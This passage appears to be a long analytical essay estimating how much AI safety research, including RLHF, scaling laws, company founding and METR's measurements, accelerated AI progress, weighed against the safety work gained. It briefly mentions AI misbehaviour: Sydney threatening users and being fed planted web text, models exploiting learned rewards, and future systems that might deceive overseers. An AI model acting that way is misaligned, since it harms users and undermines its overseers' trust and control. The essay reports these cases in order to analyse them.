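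But that increase counts as an effect of ChatGPT only if nothing else would have caused it at about the same time. Christiano argued that the gap between what models could do and what people believed they could do would have closed anyway, probably with GPT-4. Schulman told Patel that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same boom, the formula for a single idea, $\Delta t = gD/(1+g)$, with $D$ equal to 104 days, gives Christiano's 1 to 4 weeks if the boom raised the rate of progress by between 7 and 37 per cent. Habryka's 8 weeks would require the rate to more than double, and 16 weeks is impossible because it is longer than 104 days.

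Habryka could reasonably reject the assumption. Without ChatGPT, OpenAI might have sold GPT-4 mainly to developers, who had been using GPT-3 since 2020 without much public excitement. But Microsoft was already testing a chatbot called Sydney in India in November 2022. Christiano later said in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that if GPT-4 hadn't caused much excitement either, GPT-4.5 might well have.

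In the same interview, he gave a reason to reduce any estimate of an early speed-up. He guessed that if AI development had slowed by a year in 2023, half or two-thirds of that delay would later have been made up, because researchers would have picked up the easy gains faster. If his estimate of 1 to 4 weeks doesn't already allow for this, it falls to somewhere between 2 days and 2 weeks.

These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF deserves only part of the credit. Habryka gave it at least half the credit, which would make its share of the speedup at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought imitation would have worked almost as well, so on his view RLHF's share might be a few days.

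### How good the next-best method was

Much therefore depends on how good a chatbot OpenAI could have made in 2022 without reinforcement learning. The earliest good evidence comes from the 2020 paper "Learning to summarize from human feedback". People preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only on examples, the figure was 43 per cent.

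In the InstructGPT experiments, RLHF's advantage shrank as the alternative improved. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to ordinary GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. They preferred it 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions, and roughly 60 per cent of the time when GPT-3 had been trained on the contractors' written examples. A small InstructGPT model famously beat a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, but that comparison used ordinary GPT-3, the weakest of these alternatives.

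RLHF also seems to have added very little raw ability. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams before and after RLHF, and its average score rose from 73.7 to 74.0 per cent. People found models trained with RLHF easier to use, which explains how the method could matter so much for sales even though it barely changed what the models knew.

Christiano relied on a comparison between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. In side-by-side tests he had seen, the newer model was only modestly better. According to a commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, OpenAI trained 002 to imitate the model outputs that people had rated most highly, and trained 003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. On a standard test of general knowledge run by Stanford researchers, 002 scored 56.8 per cent and 003 scored 56.9. Users disagreed about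 conversational ability. One who had tried to hold dialogues with 002 thought ChatGPT was clearly much better, while another found ChatGPT about as good as 003 and more annoying.

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have improved 003 in other ways, and because 002 also relied on human feedback. OpenAI had to sample answers and have people rate them, which is most of the RLHF pipeline. Some commenters counted this as a kind of reinforcement learning. The similarity between the models therefore shows that OpenAI could have managed without the last step of the pipeline, but not that imitating human-written text would have been enough.

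Schulman's account supports this reading. He told Patel that one round of training on human-written dialogues would not have been enough, because it is hard to train a model to match text it wouldn't have produced itself. He said that several rounds of training on the model's own answers, edited by people, could have got "pretty close", though it would have taken non-trivial work. He also said that 003 with a chat interface would have come decently close to ChatGPT, although it was worse at recognising its own limits.

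Habryka's best evidence was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released to the public as part of Bing in February 2023. It threatened some users and told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him. Gwern Branwen, a well-known writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that Sydney showed what the next-best method produced after a few months of work, and called the result economically unviable. Branwen pointed out that average scores on ordinary tests are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it.

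This is a good objection to Christiano's side-by-side tests, since a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about its worst answers. But Sydney is weak evidence about RLHF, because nobody outside Microsoft knew how the company had trained it. One commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while 002 and LaMDA, both trained without reinforcement learning, did not. The commenter took this as a sign that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney could also search the web, so users could plant text for it to find. The product was still viable. Microsoft limited the length of conversations, which stopped most of the strange behaviour, and kept Sydney running.

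Meta's LIMA study, by Chunting Zhou and colleagues, tested imitation more directly in May 2023. They trained a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no comparisons and no reinforcement learning. People judged its answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's 65 per cent of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43 per cent of the time. That looks like strong support for Christiano, though LIMA started from a different base model, which may have been better. Zhou and colleagues also wrote many of the examples in the style of a helpful assistant, when ChatGPT was already well known. LIMA was weaker on safety, as Habryka would expect. It answered safely on 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts, a rate that would produce many unsafe answers in a product with millions of users.

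The cleanest comparison I know of is AlpacaFarm, also from May 2023, which used one base model throughout. Yann Dubois and colleagues at Stanford found that reinforcement learning with a reward model raised a small model's win rate against text-davinci-003 by about ten percentage points over imitation. Generating many answers and picking the one with the highest score, roughly as LaMDA did, gave much of the same gain. This method takes more computation each time somebody uses the model, but it needs no reinforcement learning.

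The evidence favours Christiano on the quality of typical answers and partly supports Habryka on the effort needed to make a chatbot safe to sell. I'd guess that without reinforcement learning, OpenAI could have released a similar product one to six months later. If the boom that followed the chatbot's release raised the rate of progress by 20 per cent, delaying the boom by one month would have set AI progress back by 5 days, and delaying it by six months would have set progress back by about 30. The 30-day figure assumes that the boom would not have started until the delayed chatbot came out, even though GPT-4 was nearly ready.

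### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

People read Christiano's post so differently that he later added a footnote with numbers. His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who accelerated AI the most, but not among the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent during those years and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer.

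The figures are consistent. At 0.3 per cent, four years of work moves the field ahead by 4.4 days. If a hundred people each added at least 0.3 per cent, together they would account for at least 30 per cent of progress, which is high but believable for the most productive people in a field. With 1,000 capabilities researchers at the time and $\lambda = 0.5$, an average one would have moved the field ahead by about 17 hours over four years, so Christiano was crediting himself with about six times the average.

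But if the field grows from 1,000 people to 40,000 before powerful AI arrives, the lead of 4.4 days shrinks to about 17 hours. Christiano didn't say whether he had allowed for this growth. His guess also mixes RLHF with language-model training, and he thought the better argument for harm was that safety-motivated people helped train language models at all.

These estimates are compatible with ChatGPT, which was the work of many people, having sped up AI by 1 to 4 weeks. Christiano accepted that a few days is a big acceleration for one person to cause, but he didn't think that people waking up to AI a week earlier was a major harm.

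### Substitutes and descendants

By mid-2023 RLHF had become the central method for fine-tuning leading language models, according to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* (2023), a survey of its weaknesses. Simpler versions were already appearing. In May 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. They started from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. The best possible model satisfies

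$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt. When two answers to one prompt are compared, $c(x)$ cancels, so the difference between their scores depends only on the probabilities that the two models give them. Developers can put that difference into the formula for people's choices and adjust the language model directly until it fits.

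In 2024 Meta used DPO to train Llama 3, which was competitive with the leading models of the time. Meta said it had avoided more complex reinforcement learning algorithms because they tend to be less stable and harder to scale. It still collected human comparisons and trained a reward model to select good answers for Llama 3 to imitate. Other developers replaced much of the human judgement with AI judgement. In December 2022 Anthropic described a method in which an AI system compares answers for harmfulness according to written principles, and in 2023 Google researchers found AI comparisons about as useful as human ones for training a model to summarise.

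These methods show that a company no longer needs the RLHF of 2022, but they are weaker evidence about what would have happened without it. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from RLHF's objective, and AI judges work partly because RLHF and similar training made models good at following instructions. The substitutes that already existed in 2022, such as imitating highly rated answers, are a better guide to the counterfactual.

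The question for 2026 is whether RLHF also led to the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models and agents. That training mostly uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code that has to pass tests. It needs no human comparisons of outputs and often no reward model, so it doesn't use the part of RLHF that was new in 2017.

Language researchers also used reinforcement learning with automatic scores before RLHF. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook trained models in 2015 to raise a standard score for translations and summaries, and Google tried the same for its translation system in 2016. In July 2022, before ChatGPT, Hung Le and colleagues at Salesforce rewarded a model for writing programs that passed tests. These groups' results were modest, perhaps mainly because their base models were weaker.

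R1's training method still descends from RLHF. Schulman and colleagues designed PPO, the algorithm in InstructGPT, for simulated robots and games in 2017, and OpenAI's RLHF team showed that it worked on large language models. DeepSeek's mathematics paper of February 2024 simplified PPO but still used a learned reward model. For R1, DeepSeek replaced this with rules that check the answer, partly because a model can learn to exploit a learned reward. In a later stage, it brought back reward models based on people's preferences to make R1 more helpful and less harmful. Some of the newest work also uses learned rewards, such as the 2026 experiments that reward a model according to probes of its internal features.

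So RLHF probably gave companies working code, experienced staff, and some confidence that reinforcement learning wouldn't ruin a good language model. It is hard to say how much time that saved. If reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raises the rate of progress by 20 per cent, and RLHF brought that kind of training forward by two months, then RLHF moved AI progress forward by about 10 days, more than twice what Christiano's footnote implies for all his work at OpenAI. The shift is close to zero if the companies were mainly waiting for better base models.

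## The safety community's contribution as a whole

To estimate how RLHF or induction heads affected timelines, we imagine the field without that one idea but otherwise unchanged. Adding up such estimates can badly understate the effect of the whole safety community, because if one member hadn't done the work, another often would have.

Suppose two safety teams at different companies are working on the same method, and the nearest outsiders are 18 months behind. One team finishes a month before the other would have. If the method raises the rate of progress by 10 per cent, removing only the first team would delay powerful AI by less than three days, and removing only the second would not delay it at all, but removing both would delay it by 50 days. Each team can still say that somebody else would soon have done the work. *What just happened?*, a 2026 history of alignment research apparently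 by Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, claims that people justified building ChatGPT this way. The rivals most likely to have built it instead were also researchers who said they were motivated by alignment and used the same excuse.

Estimates for single papers also leave out work that never becomes a paper, such as founding a company, persuading an executive to pay for a much larger model, or deciding what other researchers measure.

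### Does the community still lead?

In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, one participant repeated Christiano's argument that safety researchers are a small part of the capabilities field and a much bigger part of the safety field. Another replied that OpenAI and Anthropic alone account for a huge proportion of the past decade's progress, and that both have close ties to safety researchers. By this argument, if helping to create those companies counts as capabilities work, the safety community did a very significant fraction of all capabilities work.

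The first participant mostly accepted this history and agreed that Barnes's 2021 prediction of considerable acceleration had held up well. The participant's explanation was that hardly anyone else in machine learning took general AI seriously at the time, so safety researchers, though a small share of the field, were a large share of the people trying to build it. Now that the companies and many ordinary researchers take general AI seriously, the participant expected much less acceleration when someone persuades one more friend to work on safety.

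Another comment in the thread disputed that this change matters so much. On this view, acceleration comes from people who think for themselves about what advanced AI will look like, lay out a conceptual roadmap, and in many cases build what is on it. Most machine-learning researchers talk about general AI because it has become socially acceptable, but still don't take superintelligence or recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) seriously. Anthropic's staff do take these ideas seriously, which supposedly helped the company catch up with OpenAI and DeepMind from very far behind.

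The forecaster Thomas Larsen writes in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* that the safety community has much better concepts than others for thinking about the future of AI, and that this is a key source of its advantage. But better concepts for forecasting AI don't necessarily help anyone build it. A contributor to *The AI people have been right a lot*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that the community had been right about the speed of progress but still thought AI would have developed in much the same way without it.

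Anthropic's rise is weak evidence for the roadmap argument, because the company also started with several of the people who had built GPT-3 and later raised a lot of money. The claim about other researchers is also out of date. Meta named its main AI group Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, so the word "superintelligence" can't carry much stigma any more, whatever individual engineers privately believe.

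The two sides were partly answering different questions. The community may have had a large effect by starting companies in 2015 and 2021, even if a newcomer in 2026 has almost none. Suppose one in five people persuaded to work on safety becomes an average capabilities researcher at a frontier laboratory. At 26 minutes per researcher-year, persuading one more person brings powerful AI forward by about 5 minutes for each year of that person's career.

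The one-in-five figure is invented, and the true share may be rising. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ngo describes Anthropic as implicitly the cultural, financial and leadership centre of effective altruism, the movement that much of the safety community comes from. He finds it plausible that the rest of the movement will mainly supply recruits to the company. Even if every recruit went there to work on capabilities, the average effect per person would be under half an hour a year. The estimate would be far too low only for the rare recruit who changes a whole laboratory's direction.

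### Scaling laws and GPT-3

The community's largest technical contribution may have been to make language models bigger. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured a model's loss, which is lower the better it predicts the next word, and found that it falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. If the model's size suits the budget and there is enough text to train on,

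$$L(C) \propto C^{-0.05},$$

where $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the computing power used in training. Ten times as much computing cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. A company could therefore train a few small models, extrapolate, and judge whether a far larger one was worth the money. Four months later OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

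Four of the ten people who wrote the scaling-laws paper later co-founded Anthropic. One of them, Dario Amodei, had also been joint lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. According to *What just happened?*, he pushed to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3, and led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics chips. He justified this largely by saying it would help alignment research. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human preferences. Irving, who was trying to get models to follow instructions, told the writer Sebastian Mallaby that after struggling for a while, his team decided to "just make the language models stronger".

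Safety may not have been the only motive. *What just happened?* reports that Amodei is understood to have also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. It originally accused him of being unwilling to hold back the scaling-laws paper, but withdrew the accusation in light of more evidence. Outsiders know about these motives mostly from interviews and colleagues' memories, so it is hard to tell how much the safety argument influenced the decision. The argument did at least help recruit people who might otherwise have refused.

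Christiano thought safety researchers' help with training language models was a stronger objection to their work than RLHF was. *What just happened?* says he had opposed the scaling strategy inside OpenAI and that Irving had supported it. People who shared the same worry about AI could therefore disagree about whether to build larger models.

### How soon others would have scaled up

Most of GPT-3's ingredients came from people with no particular interest in AI safety. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses, in June 2017. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le, also at Google, had shown in 2015 that a network classifies text better if it is first trained to predict text. Early in 2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, and separately a group at the Allen Institute for AI, got much larger gains from such pre-training. In June, OpenAI released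 GPT-1, mainly a project of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, which combined pre-training with a transformer. Google released BERT, a different pre-trained transformer, four months later.

Scaling laws also had precedents. In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported that error falls as a power of the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In September 2019 Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues at MIT predicted a large network's error from its size and its data, using only measurements of smaller networks. Kaplan and colleagues added much larger experiments on language and a rule for dividing a computing budget between a bigger model and more text.

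In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that models built by that rule were too large and trained on too little text. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher after training on more than four times as much text with the same amount of computing. The scaling-laws paper probably persuaded companies to spend more on training, but for two years it also led some of them to spend inefficiently.

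Other companies were also building larger models. Nvidia trained one with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, Google one with 11 billion that October, and Microsoft one with 17 billion in February 2020. The largest model had roughly doubled in six months. At that pace, somebody would have reached 175 billion parameters around October 2021, about 17 months after GPT-3. If having GPT-3 raised the field's rate of progress by 10 per cent during those months, it brought powerful AI forward by about 47 days. If companies' hiring and spending then enlarged the field tenfold, the gain would shrink to about 15 days.

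Three models are weak evidence of a trend, and the trend was not independent of OpenAI. Nvidia's model was an enlarged GPT-2, which was already part of Amodei's push, so without OpenAI the others might have started later or grown their models more slowly. But belief in scale was also spreading outside the safety community. The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton had argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use more computing eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. A delay of one to two years seems reasonable for GPT-3, compared with almost none for the first evidence of scaling laws.

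### Telling a rival what to build

Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind shows how one person can bring a direction of research from one company to another. In 2018 and 2019, DeepMind's leaders believed that AI needed to learn in something like a body, and most of the company's few language projects took place in game-like virtual worlds. It paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2 before Irving arrived. In Mallaby's account, which *What just happened?* quotes, Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He couldn't tell his new colleagues this, but he told them that they needed to improve, and argued that text already contains what people have learned from living in the world.

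In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, and Irving later led the development of Sparrow. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said afterwards that he had expected Sparrow to fail, because reinforcement learning alone seemed too easy. This example supports Barnes's side better than most published papers do, because a safety researcher helped a very capable laboratory change direction.

But Irving probably saved DeepMind only a short delay. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and anyone at DeepMind who doubted language models would then have seen the same evidence. If Irving gave the company a six-month head start, and its entry into language models raised the field's rate of progress by 5 per cent, he brought powerful AI forward by about 9 days. That is still a very large effect for one person, and it would not be visible in any paper.

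Anthropic's first research paper, in December 2021, shows a different way of setting an agenda. It described a general-purpose assistant that was meant to be helpful, honest and harmless. *What just happened?* objects that no such assistant existed yet, so Anthropic was inventing one to have something to align. This is partly right, since many later chatbots resemble the assistant in the paper. But Google had announced LaMDA seven months before the paper, and OpenAI was already training models to follow instructions, so chatbots would have arrived soon anyway.

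### Founding companies

Safety arguments and safety-minded donors helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies most involved in this history. Shane Legg gave talks about the risks of general AI before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and with being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have had a motive to say this, since Yudkowsky is one of his harshest critics, but other accounts also describe Yudkowsky introducing DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, an early investor. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in 2021.

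The founders are responsible for only part of what their company does, because most of its people and money would have gone elsewhere without it. Suppose a company accounts for 20 per cent of the field's research effort for five years, and 80 per cent of the company's effort would otherwise have gone into similar work elsewhere. Without the company, the field would have had 4 per cent less effort. With $\lambda = 0.5$, its progress would have been about 2 per cent slower, so founding the company brings powerful AI forward by about 37 days. If only half the company's effort would have gone into similar work elsewhere, the figure is about three months.

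Even the lower figure is about 400 times what one average researcher would do in those five years with $N$ at 10,000, and it doesn't include any effect on the other companies. Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that large language models and the race to scale them up could only have come from OpenAI. *What just happened?* is very critical of OpenAI but rejects this argument, because computing was getting cheaper and would have brought such models within other companies' reach.

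Epoch AI's 2026 table of record-setting models allows a rough check on Anthropic. The table lists models that achieved the highest score so far on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. If we delete Anthropic's models, we can see how much later another company passed each of their scores:

| Anthropic model | Days until another company passed its score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | about 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
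| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86 |

The gaps add up to about 210 days over two and a half years. On those days the best available model would have been somewhat worse, but another company had caught up by the end of each gap, so the effect is much smaller than a 210-day delay in AI progress. Anthropic's lead would shift the timeline directly only if one of its own models were the first powerful AI. If the chance of that is one in four and the lead equals the average gap of about 52 days, the expected shift is about 13 days.

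The calculation also assumes that every other company would have behaved the same without Anthropic. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made OpenAI's models better, in which case the gaps are too long. But OpenAI and Google might have released their models later with one fewer competitor and fewer of Anthropic's ideas and products to learn from, in which case the gaps are too short. Release dates are also a poor record of when a company had a model. OpenAI kept GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it, and Anthropic chose not to release an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out.

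A larger problem is that removing only Anthropic's releases from the table doesn't measure the whole community's effect. The 84-day gap after Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended when OpenAI, which also has roots in the safety community, released its preview of o1. To estimate the whole effect, we would have to remove OpenAI too and guess what Google would have done without either company. We can't work that out from a table of releases, because Google's language models after 2022 were partly a response to ChatGPT.

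### Measurement as acceleration

In the same LessWrong discussion, one participant thought Barnes was making a mistake very similar to the one she attributed to Christiano, by underestimating how much METR, which she founded, speeds up AI.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Time horizons have risen very fast. Publishing this trend could speed up AI if companies learn from it which ability to improve, investors conclude that agents will soon do valuable work, or talented people decide that the field matters.

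Some evidence suggests that METR's graph changes what people work on. *How to game the METR plot* credits it with making the community care about long tasks, and complains that 14 prompts dominated discussion of AI in 2025. But the paper's main example of overreaction is the safety community, which it says changed its timelines and research priorities because of the graph. It is less clear that engineers at AI companies needed the graph to start working on longer tasks. METR first published it in March 2025, a month after OpenAI had released its research agent, and customers were already asking for software that could finish longer jobs.

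People also read too much into the graph. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the main authors warned that the measurements are imprecise and that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work alone. A time horizon measures how much human labour the AI can replace at a 50 per cent success rate, and the AI usually works much faster. An investor who confuses the two may pay for capabilities that don't exist yet. That money would still buy chips and researchers, so correcting the misreading could reduce the acceleration a little without making the measure less useful for safety.

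Nobody in the exchange answered the charge on METR's behalf, but Christiano had given a general reply in 2023. He argued that when language-model agents are weak because few people have invested in them or understood them, this creates "dry tinder". As the incentives grow, investment rises quickly and people make the easy improvements all at once. Investing more earlier would therefore make later progress slower. *What just happened?* responds that safety researchers have used this argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back later, and that if they speed up every input, none will be left to hold it back.

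The objection is a good reason not to use the argument everywhere. It may matter less for METR, because by 2025 companies were investing heavily in agents regardless of what anyone measured. If the graph raised investment in AI by 1 per cent for a year, and each 1 per cent of investment speeds up progress by 0.4 per cent, the graph brought powerful AI forward by about a day and a half. A 10 per cent increase in investment would have brought it forward by about two weeks, but it is hard to believe that one graph caused that much investment when revenue from AI products was growing so fast.

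### Dividing the credit

Arguments about the community's contribution easily go wrong because people add up effects that overlap. For example, each of the two indispensable co-founders from the argument over ChatGPT has a counterfactual impact of 100 per cent of the company, which adds up to 200 per cent. Each figure correctly measures the effect of removing that founder alone, but their sum doesn't measure anything.

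The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing a joint result in 1953. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much the result improves when a given person joins. That person's Shapley value is the average improvement over all the orders. For a set $P$ of $n$ people, the share of person $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

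where $S$ is a group that doesn't include $i$, $|S|$ is its size, and $v(S)$ is what the group would achieve without anyone else. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the people in $S$ join before $i$.

With two indispensable co-founders, whoever joins second makes the company possible. Each is second in half the orders, so each gets 50 per cent. The shares always add up to the total:

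| Situation | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Two founders, both needed | 100% each | 50% each |
| Two teams, either one sufficient | 0% each | 50% each |
| One founder and two investors, either investor sufficient | founder 100%, investors 0% each | founder 67%, investors 17% each |

The investors in the last row both have a counterfactual impact of zero, although the company couldn't exist without at least one of them. An investor deciding where to put her money should count her impact as zero if she is confident that the other will invest. If she funds this company to claim 17 per cent of the credit and passes up a better opportunity, her money adds nothing. Nuño Sempere argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019 that altruists should replace counterfactual impact with Shapley values, but that would be a mistake for one person's choice when everyone else's behaviour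 is fixed.

Shapley values are more useful after the fact, for instance when a funder wants to divide a prize among several teams, or when people want to share out responsibility for a race between companies. They avoid the 200 per cent problem and prevent two interchangeable teams from both escaping responsibility. They are hard to calculate in practice because somebody has to estimate $v(S)$ for groups that never existed, and ten contributors can form 1,024 possible groups, counting the empty one. The shares also depend on which contributors are included. If we add Google's transformer researchers and the chip designers, the safety community's share of GPT-3 falls, even though its work hasn't changed.

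A community choosing a common policy needs a third calculation, which removes everyone who would follow the policy. In the example of the two safety teams, a rule against the work would save 50 days if both teams obeyed it and less than three days if only the leading team did. *What just happened?* recommends something close to this for individuals too, suggesting they assume they are choosing on behalf of a significantly wider range of people, partly because others copy them. This is sensible for someone whose colleagues reason the same way, but it overstates the effect of a researcher whose example won't influence rivals at Google or DeepSeek.

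Whichever method people choose, they have to apply it to both benefits and harms. One commenter on *What just happened?* called the usual defence of speeding up AI "accounting fraud", because people who make it credit the speed-up with the good effects but assume that the bad ones would have happened anyway. A researcher who says that another company would have built the chatbot should also ask whether that company would have done the safety work.

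Credit for restraint is harder to assign. Another commenter recalled that at a retreat in early 2023, a small research group in Prague discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to think and building better software around them. The group wrote nothing about these ideas and continued its theoretical work. The commenter complained that people get approximately zero credit for steps they don't take, and thought the group might have grown and attracted more money if it had pursued the ideas. Its restraint probably did little to delay AI progress, since Nye and colleagues had published their scratchpad in 2021 and ReAct had been public since October 2022. If the group had reached the same ideas three years earlier, keeping quiet could have mattered much more, but the group would have received just as little credit.

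## Weighing the speed-up against the safety gained

To decide whether a project is worth doing, a researcher has to compare how much it speeds up AI with how much safety it adds, and the two are measured in different units. One way to convert the speed-up into safety terms is to count the safety work that other people won't have time to do because powerful AI arrives sooner.

### The price of a day

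If $S$ safety researchers are working and powerful AI arrives $d$ days sooner, they lose about $S \times d$ researcher-days. With 1,000 researchers, the round figure from the earlier headcount, they lose 1,000 researcher-days, or 2.7 researcher-years, for each day sooner it arrives. Suppose a project takes one person a year and is worth an average year of safety work. The safety work gained equals the work lost if the project brings powerful AI forward by a thousandth of a year, about 8.8 hours.

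| Timeline shift | Example | Cost in researcher-days |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 minutes | a year of safety work that adds a tenth of an average capabilities researcher's output | 1.8 |
| 26 minutes | a year of average capabilities research | 18 |
| 8.8 hours | break-even for one researcher-year of safety work | 365 |
| 2 days | an idea worth 2 per cent that others would find in 3 months | 2,000 |
| 37 days | founding a company with a fifth of the field's research effort | 37,000 |

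For steady work, the comparison doesn't depend on how long she keeps going, because benefit and harm grow together. If she adds $a$ times as much to capabilities as an average capabilities researcher, the speed-up cancels a fraction

$$\frac{a\lambda S}{N}$$

of her safety work. With 10,000 capabilities researchers and $\lambda = 0.5$, that is 5 per cent when $a = 1$. She does more harm than good only if, as a by-product, she adds as much as 20 average capabilities researchers. This supports Christiano's confidence in 2021, but it relies on the safety field being small. If there were as many safety researchers as capabilities researchers, a by-product worth two average researchers would cancel her work.

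The break-even point is probably somewhat too high. Safety researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so adding one person to 1,000 speeds up the field by less than a thousandth, whereas if AI arrives a day earlier, every researcher loses a full day. If $\mu$ measures the returns to parallel effort in safety research, a year's work breaks even at $\mu/S$ years. That is 4.4 hours when $\mu = 0.5$, and less than 2 hours when $\mu = 0.2$. The lower value might fit research in which each step depends on the previous one, since extra people can't make up for lost time there. Even then, a speed-up of 26 minutes is well below break-even.

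### Which days the safety field loses

If powerful AI would have arrived in exactly five years and now arrives two days sooner, safety researchers lose two days at the end of those five years rather than two days this year. At McAleese's growth rate of 21 per cent a year, the field would have about 2,600 people by then, so it would lose 5,200 researcher-days, compared with 2,000 at its current size.

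A day of safety research may also be more productive if it comes later. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano expects most effective safety work to come when people can study systems that are much closer to posing a risk. Such systems might deceive their overseers or exploit errors in their rewards, so researchers could test their ideas on real examples.

Some contributions also make the safety field grow sooner. Suppose a new product alarms people and leads donors to hire safety researchers a week earlier than they otherwise would have. If everything that follows also happens a week earlier, the field still goes through its later, larger stages, and it loses a week at its present size. In general, the cost is roughly

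$$d\,\bigl[c\,S_{\text{end}} + (1-c)\,S_{\text{now}}\bigr],$$

where $S_{\text{now}}$ and $S_{\text{end}}$ are the sizes of the field today and when powerful AI arrives, and $c$ is the share of its growth that follows the calendar. Universities train new researchers at their own pace, for example, so that part of the growth doesn't speed up when AI does. With half the growth tied to the calendar, a two-day shift costs about 3,600 researcher-days.

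This formula helps to assess Christiano's view that getting a wake-up like ChatGPT a week earlier did no major harm. One of his reasons was that so little work to reduce AI risk was happening per week in 2018. If 100 people were doing such work (an illustrative figure), losing a week of it means losing 700 researcher-days, or about two researcher-years. But a 2018 week is the right one to count only if all the later growth in safety research also came a week earlier. If none of it did, and the field has 2,600 people at the end, the loss is 50 researcher-years.

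The truth is probably somewhere in between. By McAleese's estimates, the technical safety field doubled between 2022 and 2025, a period that includes the excitement over ChatGPT. That fits Christiano's account, but the field might have doubled anyway. Even a loss of 50 researcher-years could be justified. If RLHF was a first step towards better methods, as Christiano hoped, and the early work later saves 2,600 people a week each, that would make up for the loss, since 2,600 weeks is about 50 years.

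A count of researcher-days leaves out the time that laws and institutions need. Adding the roughly 500 people McAleese counted in policy and other non-technical work lowers the break-even point to 5.8 hours, but parliaments don't pass laws in proportion to the number of people who study them. A shift of a few hours would almost never determine whether a law takes effect in time, but if it did, the harm could be far greater than the loss of research.

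The count also assumes that safety work makes people safer. A company might hold back a system while it believes the risk of disaster is 10 per cent, then deploy it when a new safety method brings its estimate down to 4 per cent. If the true risk is still 8 per cent, the method has put people in more danger, even though it made the system safer, because the company would otherwise have held the system back. However, the count also leaves out the benefits of powerful AI, such as better medicine, which would come sooner too.

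### If others would have done it anyway

A commenter on Christiano's post argued that his work on RLHF must have been roughly neutral if others would soon have done it anyway, as the usual defence holds, and was otherwise harmful because it advanced capabilities.

Christiano rejected both halves of the argument. He replied that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that in most of science and engineering this is the main effect any work has. He added that even if nobody else would have done the work, one still has to compare the harm with the benefit.

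We can check this with the formula for a single idea. Suppose an idea makes safety researchers more productive by a fraction $s$, and without her they would have got it $D_s$ years later. It speeds up capabilities by a fraction $g$, and capabilities researchers would have got it $D_c$ years later. If the safety field stays the same size, publishing does more good than harm when

$$s\,D_s > g\,D_c.$$

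When the two delays are equal, they cancel, and only $s$ and $g$ matter. So a short delay makes the decision less important, but it doesn't change whether an idea is harmful or useful.

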